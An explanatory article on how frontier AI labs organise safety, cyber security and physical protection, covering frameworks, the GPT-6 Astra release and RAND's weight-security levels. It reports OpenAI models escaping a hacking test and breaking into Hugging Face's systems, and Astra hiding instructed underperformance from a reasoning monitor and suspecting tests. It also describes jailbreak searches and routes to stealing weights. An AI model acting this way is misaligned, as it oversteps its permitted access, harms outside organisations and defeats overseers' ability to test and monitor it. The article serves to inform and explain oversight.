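# How frontier AI labs organise safety, cyber security and physical protection

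## What frontier AI labs protect and how the work is usually divided

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are stand-alone companies. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger groups, and Meta builds its models alongside Facebook and Instagram. They all have things that other people want to steal, and the products they sell can do damage, so they employ several kinds of protective staff. AI safety teams limit the harm the models do. Cyber security teams protect the models and the research behind them from theft and intrusion. Corporate security teams, which some companies call physical security or asset protection, look after people, buildings and equipment.

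### What a lab has to lose

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards the lab uses to stop people from misusing its own service, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. A copy would be useful to a foreign government, a competitor or a criminal group, and an employee with the right access could give it to any of them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that the company defends itself against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states.

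An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole (2026) pointed out that the student gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. He worries about foreign rivals distilling models on an industrial scale, and about criminals of all kinds using student models once someone releases them openly. Encrypting the weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier gets the teacher's answers as a customer or by posing as one.

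Unpublished research methods are harder to secure than weights because researchers have to read and discuss them to do their jobs. The Indian Express also recounts that an intruder broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took information on its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels that all staff could read. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices also told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one repository, and that anyone with access to it could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one does not hold the weights. The shared repository's disorder may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it for them. Google has had a similar problem with an insider. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury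 convicted a former employee in a case over thousands of pages of confidential AI material, which the charges said the employee had stolen for China.

Smaller groups also target customer data. In late October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a cyber security startup, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information for customers and partners, and basic user account records. Earlier, in July, three researchers at another security firm, Hacktron AI, used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. Hacktron reported its findings to OpenAI.

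Staff, especially executives, face dangers common to prominent companies. The duties in OpenAI's *Protective Intelligence and Threat Analyst* advertisement include monitoring geopolitical, social and activist developments that may put employees, infrastructure or events at physical risk, and briefing the people who guard executives when they travel. Offices need protection partly because conversations in them can be recorded. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Some office hazards do not involve an attacker. Under Anthropic's *Head of Resilience Operations, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, the same person runs the guards and workplace health and safety, including chemical hygiene in research laboratories where that applies.

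AI labs often rent their computing sites, the data centres where models train and run. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029. The owners of rented sites presumably control who enters. But Anthropic has also advertised for someone to run physical security at every "Anthropic-spec" data centre, from groundbreaking onwards, to protect against sophisticated, well-funded adversaries.

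Labs also need to protect the public from harm caused by users or by the models themselves. Meserole told Congress that groups with links to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in cyber attacks, from reconnaissance to the removal of stolen data, and that fairly unskilled criminals were making and selling AI-generated ransomware. In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking skills, which was run with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's published account, they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

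### What each function protects, and from whom

Two questions are enough to tell the functions apart in most cases: what does the team protect, and from whom?

AI safety protects people, most of them outside the lab, from harm by the lab's own models, whether a user misuses a model or the model does harm that nobody asked for. Cyber security protects the lab's systems, code, data and model weights from anyone, including employees, who would break in, steal or tamper. Corporate security protects staff, executives, offices and equipment from accidents and from people who would attack, rob or spy on them in person. The cyber security team therefore protects the same models that the AI safety team treats as a source of danger.

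Anthropic divides the work in nearly the same way. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sorts the company's goals under four headings. Security means preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Safeguards means preventing dangerous use of them, by customers or within Anthropic. Alignment means ensuring that the models do not cause harm on their own. Policy means working out and arguing for a way governments could manage AI risks across the industry. Safeguards and Alignment together make up what the definition above calls AI safety, and none of the four headings covers guarding people and offices. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous model abilities to the protections they call for, requires such roadmaps. Anthropic grades itself against these public goals but does not call them hard commitments.

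The two questions are more useful for dividing duties than for classifying incidents, because some incidents involve both AI safety and cyber security. When OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, they were acting against the aims of the tasks they had been given, which is a failure of AI safety. They also got out through holes in OpenAI's infrastructure, and closing such holes is cyber security work.

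### Loose use of "safety" and "security"

Few people outside the labs follow these divisions, and the labs' own job titles don't follow them either. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Britain and the United States declined to sign a Paris summit declaration that called for "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed on what "security" means, but not "safety". They defined AI security as protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data).

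They disagreed about what safety means. Some used it to mean that a system works reliably, for example that a self-driving car stops at a red light or a medical tool recognises the symptoms of a disease. Others included deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks, which are tricks users employ to get a model past its safeguards. The disagreement mattered because a government that treats safety as a branch of security may stop funding work on bias. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, thought that rigid definitions could backfire. He also feared that people would come to equate "safety" with censorship, even though it covers things like keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

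There is less agreement about what "security" covers than Axios suggested. *Foundational Security Practices*, published by the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, includes "misuse and exploitation" of models under security, along with their theft and loss. Anthropic puts misuse under Safeguards, separate from Security. The British institute still tests models for labs under its new name, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists it among the outside evaluators of the company's models. That testing is AI safety work by the definition used here, regardless of the institute's name.

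Safety and security are even harder to tell apart in translation, because Spanish uses "seguridad" for both. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports the return of Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's former head of "seguridad". Madry had led Preparedness, the team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models, but a reader might think he had run physical or cyber security.

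"Corporate security" is the most misleading label, because OpenAI and Anthropic use it for different jobs, so the description of a team's duties is a more reliable guide than its title. At OpenAI it means the protection of "people, places, and operations", according to the company's *Corporate Security Program Manager* advertisement. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) describes Corporate Security as a cyber security team that protects laptops, phones, staff identities, collaboration tools and company data. Anthropic's counterpart to the OpenAI team is called Global Safety, Intelligence, and Security, where "safety" means workplace safety. OpenAI's cyber security staff protect "technology, people, and products", according to its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, so "people" fall within the remits of two OpenAI teams.

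### The teams at five companies

No frontier AI lab publishes a full organisation chart, though journalists sometimes compile one, such as Wayt's (2026) chart of more than 50 executives in *SpaceX and xAI* for The Information. Any account of the typical structure is therefore an inference from job advertisements, company announcements and press reports. These sources suggest that labs have AI safety teams close to research, a cyber security team under a chief information security officer (CISO), and a separate policy department. The place of corporate security varies. OpenAI advertises Corporate Security and Security as separate departments, while Anthropic's *Head of Protective Services* advertisement places the physical security team within the company's security department. Job advertisements are decent evidence of what a team does, since applicants will hold the company to them, but weaker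 evidence of who reports to whom.

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams over much of 2026. In July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety systems, Saachi Jain was to take over for the time being, and the safety teams were to report to Mia Glaese as vice president of research and safety. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness and handed its subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) includes the denial above the original article. OpenAI said that it had research leaders for cyber security, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". In both accounts separate people are now responsible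 for separate risks, and the disagreement is over whether they still amount to a team.

Lists of names quickly go out of date under these conditions. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that, besides Heidecke, the company had lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; Joshua Achiam, once head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Two months later Madry returned, this time to work on safety alongside the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

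OpenAI's cyber security leadership has been more stable. Dane Stuckey, the CISO, joined in October 2024. Titles are unclear here too, as Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026) also called Matt Knight the CISO when he resigned in January 2026. Many people outside Stuckey's team also work on security. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive on the product side, recently took charge of an initiative to secure OpenAI's internal systems, and in August he moved a quarter of the production engineers onto security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint that involved more than 250 people from Security, Research and Applied, across more than 100 service areas.

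OpenAI's Corporate Security team runs physical security at offices and events, according to OpenAI's *Corporate Security Operations Manager, Mountain View*. It also has a post, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, for building and managing secure facilities for joint work with governments, which few software companies need to do.

Anthropic divides AI safety among at least three teams. Alignment Science, led by Evan Hubinger, studies how models come to behave as they do, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Safeguards works against misuse. The Frontier Red Team studies the cyber security risks that AI creates. In March it moved into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under the co-founder Jack Clark, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Vitaly Gudanets, who joined from Netflix as chief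 information security officer, runs cyber security, and his predecessor, Jason Clinton, stayed on as deputy, according to The Stack. Both work under the chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, whose engineering organisation includes security, according to Anthropic. Anthropic has appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, as its first chief global affairs officer, to handle policy and relations with governments.

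The two companies also assign insider risk (leaks, theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access) to different teams. OpenAI recruits for it in its cyber security team, while Anthropic groups it with intelligence and investigations on the physical security side.

In the table, "not established" marks a name that still needs confirmation. The company may well have made it public.

| Company | AI safety | Cyber security | Corporate security | Policy | Named by |
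|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Preparedness (Saachi Jain, head of safety; Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety) | Security (Dane Stuckey, CISO) | Corporate Security (head not established) | Not established | Engadget, Constantin, The Indian Express, OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Alignment Science (Evan Hubinger); Safeguards (head not established); Frontier Red Team (in Jack Clark's Anthropic Institute) | Security (Vitaly Gudanets, CISO) | Global Safety, Intelligence, and Security (head not established) | Global affairs (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar) | City AM, SiliconANGLE, The Stack, Anthropic, Anthropic |
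| Google DeepMind | Not established | Google's security organisation (Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security) | Not established | Not established | Meserole |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |
| xAI | Team not established (Jimmy Ba led research and safety until February 2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Nolan (2026), in *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* |

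### Stand-alone labs and labs inside large groups

A stand-alone lab has to build each of these functions from scratch, usually while growing very fast. Knight was OpenAI's first security hire. He joined in 2020, when the company was a small research lab preparing to launch GPT-3, and by the time he left it served hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic, founded in 2021, hired Clinton as its first CISO in April 2023. His Databricks biography, *Jason Clinton*, lists his responsibilities there as detection and response, compliance, security engineering, physical security and IT. Physical security alone has since grown into a function with separate leaders for executive protection, for intelligence and insider risk, and for public sector security. Early habits can persist as a lab grows. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of an academic culture of open discussion, and both have tried to keep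 some of it because it attracts researchers.

As part of a large group, Google DeepMind can draw on Google's security organisation, guarded offices and data centres, all of which existed long before Google had a frontier model to protect. Clinton had spent more than a decade at Google, most recently defending the infrastructure of its Chrome browser against persistent, well-equipped attackers. A stand-alone lab can hire such people one at a time, but hiring them does not give it the organisation they worked in.

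The Frontier Model Forum's brief suggests that the security a lab inherits from a parent company is valuable, because access controls, penetration tests and physical security are as basic to protecting AI models as to protecting any other software. It adds that labs must combine these measures with practices made for the particular risks of frontier AI, which a parent company whose business was search or social media will not have had ready. A parent company has even less to pass down on AI safety, since none of its older departments had the job of finding out whether a product might help somebody build a weapon. Even a mature parent company's security can fail, as the theft of documents from Google shows.

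Stand-alone labs still depend on other companies. Anthropic rents computing from Amazon and SpaceXAI, so its security depends partly on how well those companies guard their buildings. It has to obtain by contract the protection that Google DeepMind can get from colleagues at Google.

xAI has moved from one group to the other. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it on 2 February 2026, as SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026) records, and set about fitting a research company into the faster engineering culture of its new parent. Ba, the co-founder responsible for safety as well as research, announced his departure eight days after the deal. In March Musk wrote that xAI had not been built right the first time and that he was starting again from the foundations, a remark that Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another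 Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported along with the exit of yet another founder. Who took over safety from Ba is not established, and neither is whether SpaceX's own security staff now protect xAI's code and offices.

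## What AI safety teams are responsible for

People who work on AI safety at a lab do at least four jobs. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what its developers and users intend, and look for cases where it doesn't. Capability testers test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Safeguards engineers build the refusals, filters and monitors that keep users from getting such help. Investigators examine the accounts of users who seem to be seeking that help anyway, and restrict or ban those accounts.

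The jobs require different skills but depend on one another. The safeguards engineers need the testers' results because filters can be looser on a model with little knowledge of viruses. The testers need the model to perform as well as it can, because a misaligned one could do badly on purpose.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Labs coordinate these jobs through their frontier safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which extra protections are required. Companies test their models for these abilities.

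The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. It addresses harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and must have them during development as well for a Critical model.

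Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then asks what minimum abilities the model would need. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR compared with other labs' frameworks in December 2025, has levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. It also covers harmful manipulation, a risk close to the "persuasion" category that OpenAI removed from its own framework in 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet Californian and European legal requirements, and this one includes manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

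Anthropic has changed its approach the most. It rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It sets thresholds for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones, carry out serious sabotage, or automate research. None of the thresholds is specifically about hacking, the area in which OpenAI has found its models' most dangerous abilities.

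Before it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The policy now lists measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies, and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. OpenAI has a narrower exception, which lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must say so publicly and remain more protective than that competitor.

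The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it makes the commitments harder to rely on. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, preferred honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already found companies' promises vague in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite and cover only what companies had written, so a lab's practice may be better or worse.

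### GPT-6 Astra from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated Critical in cyber security, so the process leading to its release tested the framework more than usual.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, until it had set stricter requirements for them. It restarted the main one on 28 August.

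Astra then had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's own staff could use it widely. In one later test, researchers gave it the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and left a tempting target in the surrounding infrastructure, to see whether it would attack that instead of doing the work. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently at other times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that in a simulation of internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 8.83% of tasks, against 2.56% for Sol.

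OpenAI starts its tests for dangerous capabilities with automated ones, for which it sets a pass mark in advance. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. In biology, Astra passed three of the four tests for the High level. One of them was a set of 60 questions about laboratory know-how, on which the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. OpenAI makes this adjustment because safety training makes a model refuse questions it could answer, so counting refusals as failures would underestimate its abilities. Astra passed none of the four biology tests for the Critical level, so it stayed at High. It did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

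The cyber security results were harder to interpret. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, with up to 64 subagents and no hints from people. It broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Within 12 hours, it also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of the operating system. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but failed against fully hardened targets.

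One of the two definitions of Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Two successes in OpenAI's own lab and a series of failures in Irregular's do not clearly meet that definition, but OpenAI still chose the higher rating. Under the framework, scores inform OpenAI's judgement but do not replace it, and OpenAI has treated other models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI was cautious in this case, but a less cautious company could use the same discretion to explain away a bad score.

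All of these tests rely on the model trying to do well. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when instructed to, but not that it did so on its real tests. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

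If a model crosses a threshold, staff must write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It covers how the model could cause severe harm, what protections are in place against this, how well they work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and propose others. For Astra, the group based its recommendation on an internal report, and executives then approved the release. OpenAI published only a summary of that report because the full text could help attackers.

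Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of tying its main assessment to each release. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and the company adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. Anthropic must get outside review only in limited cases, such as when a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. GovAI welcomed the new reports' transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

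### How a safety finding creates security work

The frameworks also contain security requirements, because a stolen model can be run without the lab's filters. METR found measures to protect model weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks. At OpenAI, any model that reaches High in any of the three areas needs security controls of a matching standard. If a model scores well on virology questions, the CISO may therefore have to tighten access to its weights.

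Astra's cyber rating led OpenAI to encrypt the model's checkpoints (copies saved during training), restrict access to them, isolate riskier research from the internet and other internal networks, and pause work that did not yet comply. The CISO is also one of the officers who may propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

In October 2024, Anthropic was preparing for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its planned measures, listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), went well beyond filters. Nobody would have permanent high-level access to the model weights, and staff would need a colleague's approval for temporary access. Anthropic would use fake weights to lure and detect intruders. It would also have its offices swept for listening devices, which is a job for corporate security.

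The safety team's assessment of the threat also determines how much security is enough. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which works on many kinds of request, than through theft. For its more advanced thresholds, Anthropic now recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, but it has not promised to do so unilaterally. SL4 is the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND that rates how strong an attacker a lab can withstand.

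### The head of preparedness

OpenAI created the post of head of preparedness in 2023, and Aleksander Madry was the first to hold it. The post later became vacant. OpenAI advertised it at up to $555,000 and filled it in February 2026 with a recruit from Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic do similar enough work that an Anthropic employee is an obvious candidate for OpenAI's head of preparedness. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports paralleled documents that Anthropic had introduced. The salary suggests that few people can do the job, but the published rules give its holder little formal power. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 lists the heads of preparedness and safety systems among several officers who may propose changes. The Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation on a release. It is not established whether the post survived the later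 reorganisation of OpenAI's safety teams.

### Safeguards against misuse

Astra has several layers of defence against dangerous requests. The model itself may refuse. It refused 91.5% of a set of cyber security prompts designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for Sol. In riskier uses, software also monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer if it detects a pattern that often comes before harmful content. A fast filter checks every conversation for biology, chemistry and hacking, and passes anything relevant to a slower model that reads the answer and can block it.

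OpenAI attacks these defences itself before release. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. The searches found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then countered. Four outside firms looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI still expects some to exist, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

Stricter filters also block some requests from honest users. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra with requests it had labelled harmful or harmless. The model refused 82.9% of the harmful ones, up from 66.2% for Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI addresses this problem by checking who the user is. For example, defenders use working demonstrations of software flaws to decide what to fix first. Astra ordinarily completes 2.4%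 of requests for these demonstrations, but it completes 92% for vetted users of the Daybreak Blue programme.

Investigators deal with patterns that don't show up in any single answer, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits together. An account that exceeds a set level of risk gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter filters, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Many people reach the model through another company's product, so OpenAI lets those companies label each end user's traffic, making it possible to act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI admits that bans are a coarse tool, since an attacker and a defender can make the same request.

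Few software engineers can judge where ordinary chemistry ends and help with a weapon begins. Anthropic and OpenAI both recruited specialists in chemicals and explosives in 2026 to work on preventing misuse. These specialists can write realistic tests, tell the safeguards engineers which details matter, and judge whether a blocked answer was really dangerous. Chemistry probably needed the extra expertise. OpenAI puts biology first because the worst biological cases are worse, and it uses biological tests as the indicator for chemical risks too, so it learns less directly what a model knows about chemical weapons. Neither company has a capability threshold for conventional explosives. Protection against them depends mainly on everyday usage rules and filters, where a specialist's judgement matters more because there is no formal test.

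The specialists' work itself needs protection. OpenAI has written detailed scenarios of how different attackers might develop biological weapons, and uses them to test its safeguards. It shows the scenarios only to selected outsiders, because publishing them could give attackers a guide to making such weapons.

### What a safety team can stop

Safety staff have the most direct control over individual users and tasks. Their systems automatically block answers and pause suspicious agents, and their investigators can ban accounts. Inside OpenAI, a new model that fails its alignment tests cannot go into wider use. Safety staff still share control with others. For example, when OpenAI's monitors rate a model's behaviour as highest priority, the alert goes to the security team.

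AI safety teams advise on releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can decide whether the framework applies to a model, approve the threat models and demand further tests. It cannot block a launch, because executives may reject its recommendation. Anthropic gives more formal power to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions on development and deployment, jointly with the chief executive for Risk Reports, and reviews major contracts. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in the twelve frameworks and found only Anthropic's described in detail.

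Some frameworks also set conditions under which development should stop, without anyone having to persuade others to stop it. METR found such conditions in eight of the twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has since narrowed its commitment. It now commits to delaying a model that can automate AI research only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though it says it may pause in others.

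Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rule. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, which is less than a full halt. In its announcement, OpenAI said safeguards at this level must prevent attackers from using the model against hardened systems and quickly contain the model's own unauthorised actions. These are goals, and an outsider could not use them to check whether OpenAI had met the standard before it resumed the delayed work.

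## How cyber security teams protect models and research

The SL4 standard that Anthropic recommends to the industry comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out a scale for how well a lab can resist theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others need the resources of a large state, and Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

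### The five security levels

RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the skill, money and staff behind them, then defined each security level as the protection a lab needs against one class. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 has also taken every measure listed for SL1 and SL2. The table summarises the definitions and gives a few of the measures RAND adds at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Some of the added measures |
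|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access to weights, restricted interfaces, an insider threat programme |
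| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, staff who can find unknown software flaws |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers |

The same government may be behind an SL4 attack or an SL5 attack, depending on how badly it wants the weights. RAND assigns to SL4 the operations that top countries can run more than 100 times a year, and to SL5 the handful they care about most. Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he said that SL4 might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets, for example,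 but he expects the leading labs to be much higher on such lists.

RAND leaves others to decide which level a given model needs. Its scale covers only the theft of weights, so a lab could rate highly on it and still lose its research methods or fail to notice tampering with its training data.

### From SL3 to SL5

At SL3, RAND assumes that an attacker already has some advantage the lab doesn't know about, such as an employee's access or a software flaw that nobody has reported. The lab therefore needs two independent layers of security, so that the weights stay safe if one fails. It also has to reduce the number of people and programs that touch the weights, since each is a possible way in. The precautions extend to all its suppliers, including those that provide air conditioning.

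SL4 calls for four independent layers, because intelligence agencies may know of many unreported flaws and use techniques years ahead of public knowledge. The lab can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware with the most critical jobs. For example, a program that caps outgoing data is useless once an intruder controls the computer it runs on, so RAND recommends enforcing the cap with specialised hardware. It also recommends confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a processor is using it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

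Some SL4 measures concern the organisation more than its computers. The lab vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. Its security team can veto other departments' requests to weaken a protection.

SL5 calls for eight layers of security. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody may go near them without supervision. Only the lab or an extremely reliable supplier may provide the hardware and software. The model's computations must take a constant time, because differences in timing can leak information. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to debug a serious fault, even if it would be faster and customers are waiting.

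RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could achieve SL5 yet, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 Task Force she co-leads, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to be able to deploy SL5 within three years. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, written with researchers' productivity in mind, followed in 2026.

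The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible. So when a lab announces that it has reached SL4, its measures can be checked, but it is much less certain which attackers they would stop.

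### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers that the security half of the standard should stop, including political hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, and state-backed groups that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. The standard does not cover states that target the company specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

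Anthropic's ASL-3 is weaker against insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These employees could most easily steal the weights, and RAND makes no exception for them at SL3. Several of Anthropic's measures would still make theft harder for them.

The basic rule is that people and programs get only the access they need for their work, which the Frontier Model Forum calls least privilege. Anthropic assigns access by role and has employees log in with physical security keys. For SL3, RAND goes further and recommends that even authorised staff use the weights through an interface that makes copying difficult. Most work on a model does not require reading the raw weights, so this need not slow researchers down much.

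An Anthropic employee who needs access to model weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account would still need someone else's approval. The system would fail if two employees worked together, or if the approver accepted requests without reading them.

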